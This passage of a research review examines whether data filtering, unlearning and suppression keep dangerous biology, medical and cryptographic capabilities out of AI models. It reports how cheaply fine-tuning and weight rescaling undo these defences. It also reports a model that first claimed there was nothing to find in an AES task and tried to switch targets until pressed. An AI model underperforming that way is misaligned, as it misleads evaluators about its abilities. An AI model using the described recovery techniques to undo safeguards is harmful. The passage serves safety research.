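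Filtering a whole subject would also remove much more context than unlearning Dijkstra's algorithm, which leaves the model with textbooks' worth of related ideas about networks. The model is then prompted to invent a shortest-path algorithm with a stated running time, which reveals that a solution exists and roughly how fast it is. The people who first developed these algorithms did not have that information.

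A model can seem to reason when it is actually recalling, even if nothing was removed from its training data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to tell which of two candidates was a reinterpretation of existing science, as relativity was of earlier physics. The test used three historical cases and two invented ones. The model was right 87% of the time when it could see the names, but only 48% of the time, or about chance, when the researchers disguised them. It still got relativity right every time, apparently because the algebra made it recognizable.

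The best way to test whether a model can work out a missing subject is to use one whose training data contained nothing about it. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a 13-billion-parameter model called talkie on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, according to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026). Talkie cannot have learned the programming language Python from text of that period. *Introducing talkie* describes a test in which such models were given a few Python functions as examples and 100 attempts at each new problem. In one success, the prompt included a function that encoded text by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

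That is a small step, but it was in a language the model had not been trained on. It suggests that a model can begin to use a rule-based subject from a few examples, even if the subject was absent from its training data. It is much weaker evidence that a model could invent the subject without any examples.

### What biological models learn from permitted data

Biology is a harder test of the expectation because its facts range from near-universal physics to accidents of evolution. When Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models without viral sequences, the filtering reduced the models' ability to predict how mutations affect a virus's fitness more than their ability to predict effects on a protein's stability. They take this as a sign that some kinds of prediction transfer better from non-viral proteins. The result fits the distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts, since much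 the same physics holds viral and non-viral proteins together, while fitness depends more on the particular virus and its host.

They also fine-tuned their 3-billion-parameter models on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. The filtered model's average correlation with measurements on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. On a separate set of 16 viral experiments, the same fine-tuning closed 33% of the gap.

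The 63% figure makes the filter look weaker than it was as a relative barrier, because the unfiltered model can learn from the same measurements. The figures imply that the original gap was about 0.116:

original gap = (0.214 − 0.141) ÷ 0.63 ≈ 0.116

After both models had trained on the non-viral measurements, the gap between them had narrowed by only about a fifth, to 0.091. But the filtered model's own performance had improved by more than half of the original gap, without training on any more viral proteins. A safety case that relies on a fixed level of ability would have to account for this improvement.

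Learning about some viruses did not give the models much understanding of others. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only certain virus families from the training data, the model lost capability mostly on those families, even though it still trained on the rest. This is encouraging for a developer that knows exactly which families it is worried about, because a filter aimed at those families may work, though it may do little about any others.

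Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, looked for knowledge of human viruses in Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. For mutations in human viruses, the probabilities Evo 2 gave to different sequences had an average correlation of only 0.034 with laboratory measurements. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that makes predictions from a model's internal activity, and it reached 0.159, about as good as a protein model whose training data included viruses.

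But part of the probe's success came from its own training, because the researchers had fitted it to 5,600 measured mutations. They ran the same procedure on Llama 3.1, an ordinary language model with no training on DNA sequences. Evo 2's result was 53% better, which puts Llama's at about 0.104. Only the difference between the two results is evidence that Evo 2 had learned something relevant from other organisms. Evo 2 had a larger advantage, 77%, on a probe for how lethal influenza strains were to mice, but that probe used a few hundred examples from one kind of virus.

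Wei and colleagues describe the correlations for mutations as modest and do not think they make the model readily useful for causing harm. Their results still show that a model can score low on its ordinary output while its internal activity contains relevant information. A developer that claims a designed inability should therefore examine the model's internal activity as well as its output.

They also measured how far knowledge of one virus extends to its relatives. After further training on related species, Evo 2 could predict a species it had not seen about as well as it predicted ordinary bacterial DNA. When they held back a whole genus, the next larger grouping, its predictions improved by about 20% in one case and not significantly in the other. So a filter that removes one dangerous species but keeps its closest relatives would offer little protection.

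None of these experiments tests whether a model can infer tacit laboratory knowledge, where filtering should last longest. Protein and DNA models learn from sequences, in which evolution leaves strong regularities. The protein results therefore provide little evidence about whether a language model could infer an unpublished bench technique from ordinary laboratory manuals.

### What a frontier model worked out

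The models that failed to reinvent algorithms had at most 12 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for larger ones. By July 2026, a frontier model had gone well beyond reinventing textbook methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK that experts had missed in two years of review. HAWK is a proposed digital signature method designed to prevent forgery, even by someone with a quantum computer.

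HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that could be found this way. Claude found one, which cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody had put HAWK into use.

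The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together. The decisive idea was nearly dropped when one copy rejected it as infeasible, but another pursued it, and the two eventually agreed that it worked.

No filter could have removed this fact from the training data, because nobody had written it down. It followed from HAWK's public design and from mathematics that has many other uses. To keep a model from finding such weaknesses, a developer would have to remove much of that mathematics or make the model worse at reasoning. So for systematic knowledge, removing known attacks may do little to stop a strong model from finding new ones.

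The result is limited evidence about filtered models because Anthropic had not filtered cryptography out of Claude, and Claude began with an extensive review of published work. It also had mathematical software and help with project management from a researcher who was not an expert in lattices. Claude was therefore "unaided" only in the sense that no human supplied the key idea. A model trained without cryptography might have failed, particularly if it could not read the literature. Nobody has published that experiment at this scale.

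A second discovery from the same project shows how easily a lack of effort can be mistaken for inability. Anthropic asked Claude to improve the best attacks on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Claude first replied that there was nothing easy to find, and a test that stopped there would have recorded a failure. Claude later tried to switch to a different target, but after a researcher repeatedly told it to keep going, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

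The two discoveries also differed in how hard they were to check. The HAWK attack can be run in full on a computer, so it was easy to see that it worked. The AES attack is far too slow to run. Claude found it in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Checking can therefore be slow even in mathematics. It should hold back a filtered model's user much more in a biology laboratory, where each check may need materials and skilled staff.

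### When the information is in the prompt

A user who has the missing information can supply it, so the model does not need to infer it. In the algorithm study, step-by-step hints more than doubled Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average success rate, while general hints added only 9 points, so the details evidently mattered more than the broad idea. Even with step-by-step hints, the same model succeeded in only 5% of attempts at Hierholzer's algorithm, which finds a route that uses every connection in a network exactly once.

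The open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues was less demanding. They had Claude write questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract of the relevant paper to hand. A filtered model that did well therefore showed that it could find an answer in a short passage, but not that it could combine twenty papers or notice that one of them was wrong. The result establishes that filtering leaves reading comprehension intact, and many practical questions require no more than that.

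Evidence that only implies the answer is harder for a model to use. Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of their training examples into GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them, and the model essentially failed to identify the hidden cities. However, they did not let it write out its reasoning, and GPT-4 did better in early trials. Current models routinely reason at length, so this weakness has probably shrunk considerably.

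An AI agent with web access can search for the right passage itself, and try again if it reads the wrong one, so the user doesn't have to find it. Filtering then protects only information that is hard to find, or that a model cannot use without a deeper understanding of the subject. Maiwald and colleagues raise a similar concern about protein models that look up related sequences while making a prediction, because they could look up viral proteins they were never trained on.

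O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, the fine-tuning method that disrupts a model's processing of a chosen subject, could fill part of this gap. Filtering had kept the knowledge out of the models' weights, and adding circuit breaking stopped them from answering the biology questions correctly even when the prompt included the abstract. However, attacks that combined different methods defeated every defence the researchers tested.

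A closed model's ability to use supplied information can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without dangerous biology and keep that material in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. The provider could also change who has access without retraining. With an open-weight model, the user chooses what the model can search, so the developer can restrict only its own database.

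## Does filtering resist fine-tuning better than unlearning?

In the main comparisons so far, filtered models needed more fine-tuning than unlearned models to recover the missing capability. The reported advantage ranges from 1.5 times to more than ten times, depending on the filter, the attack and what counts as recovery. In October 2026, a group of researchers argued that this advantage may come from the form in which a developer happens to store the weights rather than from what the model lacks.

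### How the unlearning methods work

When a language model processes a sentence, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The activations contain information extracted from the sentence so far, which later layers use to predict what follows. The unlearning methods in these experiments disrupt the activations for text from the forget domain, with as little change as possible to those for other text.

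RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP, does this with a random vector. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, write the method as two errors that training reduces together:

forget error = average of ‖M(x) − c·u‖² over text from the forget domain

retain error = average of ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖² over other text

M(x) is the model's activations at one chosen layer when it reads text x, and M₀(x) is the original model's activations at the same layer. The random vector is u, and c sets its length. Reducing the forget error pushes the activations towards the same meaningless vector whether the text is about influenza or Ebola, which leaves later layers little usable information. Reducing the retain error keeps the activations for other subjects close to those of the original model.

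RMU changes only a small part of the network. When Rathi and Radford used it as their baseline, they updated the middle layer and the two layers before it. In their largest model, that left 29 of the 32 layers unchanged from pretraining.

Circuit breaking has a similar aim but no fixed target. It trains the model's activations on forget-domain text to be at right angles to the original model's activations on the same text. If later layers extract a piece of information from a particular direction, that information is no longer there. O'Brien and colleagues did this by adding small trainable matrices, called low-rank adapters (LoRA), at six layers of their model.

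They also tried combining circuit breaking with latent adversarial training. At each step of latent adversarial training, the developer searches for a change to the model's activations that would make it show the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite that change. The aim is to reach capabilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out. The combination performed about as well as circuit breaking alone, though it tended to hold up better against some prompt-based attacks.

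O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR, the method from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which trains a model directly against simulated fine-tuning attacks. They considered it expensive and delicate, and earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's other abilities. These are good reasons, but the experiments therefore don't compare filtering with a defence designed specifically to survive fine-tuning.

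### Why a little training brings the knowledge back

These training objectives measure activations, not whether the knowledge is still in the weights. A model can produce useless activations because a single step in a long computation is disrupted. The facts may still be stored in the layers before or after that step, in which case further training only has to repair the step.

Fast relearning does not prove that the knowledge survived unlearning, because a model that knows a lot about neighbouring subjects might also learn the missing one quickly. A better test uses training data that does not contain the answers. In 2024, Deeb and Roger chose facts that were independent of each other, unlearned all of them, retrained the model on some and tested it on the rest. Learning one fact could not teach the model another, so any improvement on the held-out facts had to come from knowledge still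 in the weights. For facts learned in pretraining, no unlearning method they tried came close to halving the model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining.

In one exception, unlearning seemed to completely remove invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Tests that use facts added after pretraining may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge of virology, which a model learns from many documents over a long training run.

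O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WikiText, a collection of ordinary encyclopaedia text that could hardly have supplied the missing knowledge. The models protected by circuit breaking quickly began answering the biology questions again, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, so they could undo an unlearning defence without meaning to.

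Unlearning can also fail before anyone fine-tunes the model. Wang and colleagues applied RMU to models that reason in writing before they answer, and accuracy on WMDP fell as intended. But according to an AI judge, 19.7% of the written reasoning in one 8-billion-parameter model still contained relevant knowledge, ruled out wrong options or pointed to the right one. A developer who checked only the final answers would have missed this. RMU also made a larger reasoning model noticeably worse at difficult mathematics and science questions.

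### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

If the problem with unlearning is that old knowledge survives in the weights, a developer could use distillation to train a new model that behaves like the unlearned one. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to imitate the predictions of an existing model (the teacher). If the student starts from random weights and the teacher is an unlearned model, knowledge that no longer affects the teacher's predictions should not reach the student.

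In 2025, Lee and colleagues distilled an unlearned model into a new one. Rathi and Radford report that the distilled model could match one trained only on harmless data, which suggests that much of the knowledge still hidden in the unlearned model was not passed on. O'Brien and colleagues describe this work as a proof of concept, because the distilled models had at most 500 million parameters and the attacks lasted at most 500 steps.

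Distillation falls between unlearning and filtering. As with unlearning, the developer starts from a model that has already learned the subject and can use that model's knowledge to define what to remove, which is useful where dangerous text is hard to recognise with a classifier. As with filtering, the developer has to train a model from scratch, which gives up unlearning's main advantage, its low cost. The student can also learn any dangerous knowledge that remains in the teacher's predictions, so if the teacher was poorly unlearned, the student will probably retain some of that knowledge.

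### Two measurements of the advantage

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their 6.9-billion-parameter models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP collection of biology papers, which they had also used to build their filter. They trained on its 24,453 documents twice, for a total of 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times on each model, changing all the weights in two runs and training only small adapters in the other two. The baselines were unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training.

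The researchers ran each fine-tuning run until the data ran out and tracked scores on biology questions, but they did not define a point at which a model counted as recovered. By this measure, the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, whereas other researchers had repeatedly undone earlier defences in several hundred steps or fewer. The claim that filtering is more than ten times as resistant therefore roughly compares how long each defence held, and is not a ratio of two recovery times.

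Filtering did worse than circuit breaking when the prompt included 16 example questions with answers. It also did surprisingly badly on multiple-choice questions when the attacker altered the model's activations instead of its weights. The same alterations failed when the answer options did not appear together in the prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that they mostly helped the model exploit shortcuts in multiple-choice tests. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to both attacks.

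Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted other medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did, and counted the tokens this took. For each model, they chose the learning rate (which controls the size of the training updates) that reached that level fastest. This matters because an attacker would also look for the fastest setting, and a badly chosen one can make any defence look strong.

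| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
|---|---|---|
| Removed subject | Weapons-related biology | Medicine |
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.8 billion parameters |
| Unlearning baseline | Circuit breaking, alone or with latent adversarial training | RMU |
| Measure | Score on biology questions | Loss on medical papers |
| Stopping rule | End of the data | Same loss as the unfiltered model |
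| Advantage of filtering | More than 10 times | 1.5 times for documents, 3 for loss masking, 13 for token removal |

Rathi and Radford summarise their result as a tenfold advantage, but only token removal, the strictest of their three filters, comes close to that figure. Document filtering, the kind O'Brien and colleagues used, took only 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens to overcome as RMU. Filtering resisted fine-tuning better than unlearning in both experiments, but the size of document filtering's advantage differed widely between them.

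Differences in filtering probably explain some of the disagreement, because medical text is so common that more of it gets through. The measures also differ. Loss on medical papers can fall quickly once a model picks up their vocabulary and style, even if it has learned few medical facts.

The unlearned model's medical loss started at about three times that of the token-removal model but fell steeply within a couple of fine-tuning steps, while the filtered models improved more gradually. One would expect such a quick drop if the unlearned model's knowledge had survived.

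### Suppressing the subject during pretraining

A filtered model never trains on the deleted documents, so nothing pushes it away from the subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried to add such a push with false biology papers, but these seemed to slow relearning only slightly. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success with a simpler method in *DETER*.

The researchers first removed the documents with the most medical content from the training data, up to 20% of all tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. This step adjusts the weights to make those documents less likely. The extra steps add about 2% to the training computation.

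To test resistance, they used the same measure as Rathi and Radford. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss on other medical papers matched the unfiltered model's, again choosing the fastest learning rate for each. These are the results for models with about 1 billion parameters:

| Defence | Tokens to recover | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.0 times |
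| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4 times |

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model whose training data they had already filtered, so their figures show how much unlearning adds to filtering. Filtering cannot be compared with unlearning alone from these results because they did not test a model that was only unlearned.

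The experiment does give a good comparison of gradient ascent during and after pretraining. At 521 million parameters, the researchers also applied gradient ascent to a filtered model after pretraining, using the same medical documents. Recovery then took only 1.06 times as many tokens as for filtering alone. When they spread the gradient ascent over pretraining, recovery took 13.5 times as many. The procedures also differed in that gradient ascent after pretraining needed an extra term to protect the model's other abilities. Still, the timing of the suppression seems to matter far more than the method.

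A high loss before the attack was again a poor predictor of resistance. Training algorithms usually keep running averages of past gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for ordinary training and for suppression. When they used shared averages instead, the finished model had a much higher loss on medicine, but nearly all of the increase disappeared within the first few steps of the attack. Sharing also did far more damage to the model's knowledge of biology, which it was supposed to retain.

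None of these defences lasted long in absolute terms. At 40,960 tokens per step, the filtered model caught up after two or three steps and the suppressed model after about 51. Even 51 steps used only 0.01% as many tokens as pretraining. Three steps makes filtering look almost useless compared with the 10,000 steps in the biology experiment.

But a filtered model can match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers without regaining its medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi also measured loss on the correct answers to medical questions. Before the attack, the loss of the filtered model with 521 million parameters was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's. A few steps later, when it had caught up on the papers, its loss on the answers was still 1.54 higher.

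This helps explain why the experiments' results on filtering differ so much. O'Brien and colleagues measured scores on questions, while Rathi and Radford counted training tokens only until the loss on papers matched. Rathi and Radford's token counts, like Glarou and Jaggi's, probably underestimate the training needed to restore useful medical ability. The ratios between defences may also change with a better measure. When Glarou and Jaggi continued their attack well past the stopping point, the suppressed model remained worse at medical questions than the document-filtered model, but by the end it was no longer worse than the token-filtered one.

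Suppression also worked without filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's smallest model (113 million parameters), but combining the two gave a much better balance between resistance and general ability. They suggest that filtering could matter more in larger models, because a big enough model might have room to learn medicine from the ordinary data despite the suppression. They trained each model only once and studied only one subject, so it is too early to assume that a twentyfold gain would carry over to weapons knowledge in a commercial model.

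### Can missing information guarantee slow recovery?

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that never learned a subject will not necessarily take longer to learn it than one that has only lost access to it, contrary to the intuition behind filtering. How fast a model learns depends on how its predictions respond to small changes in its weights, and two models that contain the same information can respond very differently.

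They make the argument precise with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. For filtering, they consider the mutual information between the weights and the excluded documents, which is zero if the filter is perfect. For unlearning, they consider the mutual information between the model's activations and the right answers. If that is zero, no method of reading the activations can beat guessing.

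Under Rosati and colleagues' theorem, no guarantee based only on these quantities can rule out recovery in a single training step. Such a guarantee must hold for every model with the same amount of information, including the one that recovers fastest, and they construct a model that contains no information of either kind and recovers in one step.

One of their small examples shows how this is possible. Suppose that a model multiplies its input x by two weights, a and b, and that the right answer is always x itself. The model is correct when a × b = 1. Consider two versions:

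- With a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always 0. One training step of the right size changes a to 1, and the model is then perfect.
- With a = 0 and b = 0, the output is also always 0. Changing either weight alone leaves the product at 0, so the gradient is zero and ordinary training never gets started.

The two versions' answers are indistinguishable, and neither output contains any information about x. However, only one version ever recovers, and it does so immediately.

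The first version recovers so fast because the input already contains the answer and the model only has to pass it to the output. A language model that lacks virology knowledge could recover similarly fast if it has already learned most of the concepts it needs from molecular biology. Or it could lack thousands of unrelated facts that it would have to learn one by one. Both cases are consistent with the theorem, so a developer cannot conclude that recovery will be slow just because its filter worked.

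The reverse can also happen. In another of their constructions, a model trains on one harmful example and then on many harmless ones. The later training shrinks the effect of the harmful example but never erases it, so someone could still recover it completely from the weights. Still, the more harmless training follows, the longer relearning takes. Rosati and colleagues saw a similar trend in 160-million-parameter language models, which relearned a task sooner when it had appeared late in their original training.

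### A test on the Deep Ignorance models

The theorem would matter less if all the models developers release were slow to recover, so Rosati and colleagues returned to the models from the biology experiment and rewrote the weights without changing what the models do.

This is possible because some weights affect the output only through their product. For example, 2 × 50 and 10 × 10 both equal 100, but adding 1 to the first number in each raises the first product by 50 and the second by 10. Similarly, someone can rescale parts of a language model so that every answer stays the same but each training step has a larger or smaller effect. Rescaling needs no extra data or training.

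They trained the unfiltered model and the strongly filtered one directly on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 updates. They held out 100 questions to test what the models had learned, and repeated each run three times with the training questions in a different order.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
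| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On the training questions, rescaling erased the filtered model's disadvantage. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had trained on all the biology papers. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the original signs of tamper resistance are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the form in which the weights happen to be stored.

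The experiment is too small to support such a sweeping conclusion. Accuracy on training questions partly measures memorisation, so the held-out questions are a better test of knowledge. On those, the rescaled filtered model was still 6 points behind, compared with 14.7 points before rescaling, which suggests that rescaling removed a little over half of the advantage. But the test had only 100 questions, so chance alone typically shifts a score by about 5 points. The results therefore do not show convincingly whether any advantage remained.

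It is also unclear how much biology the models learned. O'Brien and colleagues used biology papers for their fine-tuning attack, whereas Rosati and colleagues trained on questions from the test itself and kept the easily guessed ones, about a third of the total. The released filtered model scored 45.3% on the held-out questions, no better than the 46% from always choosing the longest option. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning how the test works.

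The comparison is also uneven because Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one, which might also have learned faster with the same treatment. By their own argument, a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each model. They also used one learning rate throughout. Rescaling can have an effect similar to changing the learning rate, so an attacker who searched for the best learning rate for each model might have undone much of the slowdown in the unfiltered one.

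Finally, an attack of 293 updates is short compared with 10,000 steps. The mathematics linking rescaling to learning speed applies to the simplest training algorithm, and Rosati and colleagues say that other algorithms need their own analysis. They state their conclusion more carefully later in the paper, limiting it to "these runs and budget" and adding that filtering and unlearning can both still be useful.

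The objection still weakens the case for filtering in one respect. An attacker cares how well the filtered model learns, even if the unfiltered model could have learned faster. An easy change that didn't show in the filtered model's answers raised its held-out score after the same amount of training from 45.3% to 54.0%. If that gain holds up in larger tests, a resistance figure measured on the released weights could overstate how well the model resists a determined attacker, even if filtering does slow learning.

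Rescaling also speeds up relearning after unlearning. Rosati and colleagues suppressed the ability of BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to tell world news from business news. Relearning took 280 steps in one run, but only 25 after rescaling. Without rescaling, unlearned models needed 252 steps on average, while models never trained on the task needed about 75. This shows that a model never trained on a task can sometimes learn it faster than one that has unlearned it. But the larger experiments found the opposite, the two groups of BERT-Tiny models differed in other ways, and a tiny news classifier is a poor model of weapons knowledge.

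A more decisive experiment would repeat the long attack with biology papers on both filtered and unlearned models, and let the attacker choose the learning rate and rescaling for each. The same question is open for suppression during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the fastest learning rate but did not test rescaled weights, so nobody yet knows how much of their twentyfold gain would remain if the attacker rescaled the weights.

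## What does it cost to restore a filtered capability?

An attacker who wants a filtered capability back cares about the price of restoring it, not whether filtering resists fine-tuning better than unlearning does. In the experiments so far, the computing needed to fully or partly undo a filter cost between a fraction of a cent and a little over $100. These sums leave out the cost of getting suitable training data, which may be the larger obstacle.

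### From training steps to dollars

The longest attack in the biology experiment, 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, sounds like a large undertaking. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours for their fine-tuning attacks on two H200s, which are Nvidia processors built for AI. Maiwald and colleagues take this to cover all four runs and work out a price for one run that updates every weight in the model:

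17 hours × 2 processors = 34 processor-hours for four runs

about 10 processor-hours for one full run × $5 an hour = about $50

The four runs averaged 8.5 processor-hours. Two of them trained only small adapters, which takes less computation, so 10 processor-hours is a reasonable estimate for a full run.

An estimate based on the model's size gives nearly the same answer. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the run needed 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million operations, or about 12.6 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations). An H100, the H200's predecessor, would take a little over 10 hours to do this at about a third of its top speed.

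The $50 covers the longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried, and that attack may not fully restore the capability. Maiwald and colleagues treat the lost performance as restored by the end of the run, but O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant throughout it. Matching the unfiltered model might therefore cost more, and an attacker would probably also spend some money on failed attempts.

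Even if the attack cost ten times as much, it would be cheap compared with the filtering. Running the filter took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which would cost roughly $11,500 at $4 per GPU-hour. The developer can spread that cost by reusing the filtered data for later models. But only one person has to restore the capability, because that person can publish the modified weights for everyone else to download for free.

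Maiwald and colleagues say their estimate holds only if the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model.

### Full recovery in the protein models

Maiwald and colleagues also tested recovery by fine-tuning filtered protein models on the viral proteins that the filter had removed. They counted a capability as recovered once the model matched its unfiltered counterpart. The table gives the costs for the strictest filter, which had removed all viral proteins and the non-viral proteins that resemble them.

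| Parameters | Predicting viral proteins (exaFLOPs) | Predicting effects of mutations (exaFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 (under $0.15) | under 0.15 (under $0.50) |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 ($1–1.50) | under 0.15 (under $0.50) |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 ($14–15) | 0.6–1.2 ($2–4) |
| 3 billion | 14–24 ($47–79) | 4.8–7.1 ($16–23) |

The costs assume an H100 at $4 an hour, running at 34% of its top speed. They are ranges because the researchers tested the models only every 500 steps, and less often at 3 billion parameters. The low costs for mutations at the smaller sizes mean little, since filtering had not measurably reduced that ability in those models.

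The prices for predicting viral proteins may also overstate what an attacker would pay. At 650 million parameters, the table's figure is for proteins from unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. A developer would most want to keep out proteins from the viruses on official biosecurity lists, and restoring the ability to predict those took only 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, or about $4 to $6.

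The recovered ability also held up in later use. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest models further on laboratory measurements of mutations, then tested them on held-out viral experiments. The recovered model's average correlation with the measurements was within 0.001 of the unfiltered model's, while the filtered model's was 0.063 lower. Recovery was less even on individual experiments, with a worst remaining shortfall in correlation of 0.136 in a set of 45.

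Fine-tuning slightly damaged the models' knowledge of other proteins. At 650 million parameters, it raised loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats. This was a larger change than the filtering had caused, but an attacker interested in viruses would hardly notice it. The researchers tested only fine-tuning of all the weights, so attacks that need fewer resources may also exist.

### Do larger models cost more to restore?

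In the protein experiment, larger models needed more training to recover the filtered capability. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation to recover. Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models needed about 100,000 tokens at every size.

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of unit. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes it possible to express their results in all three ways:

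| Parameters | Tokens to recover | Computation, relative to the smallest model | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 1 | 0.0058% |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 1.8 | 0.0027% |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 4.3 | 0.0012% |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 7.0 | 0.0005% |

The number of tokens needed to restore the capability hardly changes with model size, and the difference between 0.13 million and 0.10 million is less than one training step. But a larger model needs more computation for each token, so the total computation rises sevenfold. The pretraining data grows about ninefold, so the restoration tokens, as a share of that data, fall to about a twelfth of the smaller model's share.

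Rathi and Radford also gave larger models proportionally more pretraining text, so an attacker may need more tokens to restore the capability even as those tokens become a smaller share of pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues trained every protein model on the same 315 billion tokens, so in their experiment the share can fall only if the number of tokens does.

The difference in units is only part of the explanation, because the protein models did need more tokens as they grew, at least up to 650 million parameters. Between 150 million and 650 million parameters, the computation rose at least ninefold, while the model grew only about fourfold. The evidence is weaker between 650 million and 3 billion. Each token takes 4.1 times as much computation in the larger model, so the same number of tokens would have taken 17 to 19 exaFLOPs. The measured range for predicting viral proteins was 14 to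 24 exaFLOPs, so the extra computation at 3 billion parameters could be due entirely to the model's size. For predicting mutations, the number of tokens probably did rise.

One reason for the remaining difference is that each filtered model had to catch up with its own unfiltered counterpart, and for the protein models that gap grew quickly with model size. At 8 million parameters, there was almost nothing to recover. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens. The larger models did improve faster with each step, but their gap was so much wider that they needed more tokens.

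In the medical experiments the gap also widened with model size, so the target cannot be the whole explanation. The choice of metric probably matters too. A filtered model fine-tuned on medical papers can quickly lower its loss on them by picking up their style, and the unfiltered model it had to match had received no such fine-tuning. The protein models had less to gain from adjusting to style, because the removed proteins came from the same database as the rest of their training data.

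Maiwald and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every model size, whereas the medical experiments used the rate that restored the capability fastest in each model, so a skilled attacker might need less training than the protein figures suggest. They first tested their models after about 131 million tokens, over a thousand times what the medical models needed, so their measurements could not have shown whether a protein model recovered as fast as a medical one.

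None of the three experiments measured how much training a filtered model needs to reach a fixed level of ability, which matters more than matching an unfiltered model if a certain level is dangerous. Larger filtered models usually start closer to any fixed level, because filtered models still improve with size, and they learn more from each training step. A larger model could therefore need fewer tokens to become dangerous, even while needing more to match an unfiltered model of the same size.

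Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the rising cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If cost stayed proportional to size, restoring a protein model with 300 billion parameters would cost roughly $4,700 to $7,900, which might deter a curious individual but not a funded group. Suppressing medicine during pretraining makes Glarou and Jaggi's target twenty times as expensive to reach, but at the same computing prices, the cost rises only from about a fifth of a cent to about four cents.

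### Evo 2 and the limits of transfer

The protein models regained the filtered capability after training on the virus families that the filter had removed. Recovery is harder when the attacker has data only on other viruses, as shown in experiments with Evo 2, the DNA model whose developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data.

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on close relatives of a virus it had not seen. This produced the recovery described earlier in 0.72 hours on an H100, which costs about $3 at $4 an hour. Fine-tuning on more distant relatives took much longer and recovered far less.

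Fine-tuning on a broad range of human viruses also improved the model's predictions of the effects of mutations. After 28.9 processor-hours, which cost about $116, the average correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements had risen from 0.034 to 0.164. That is still weak, but close to the result of a protein model whose training data included these viruses.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on publicly available genomes of viruses that infect humans. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of options the model is choosing between at each position. DNA has four letters, so random guessing scores about 4.

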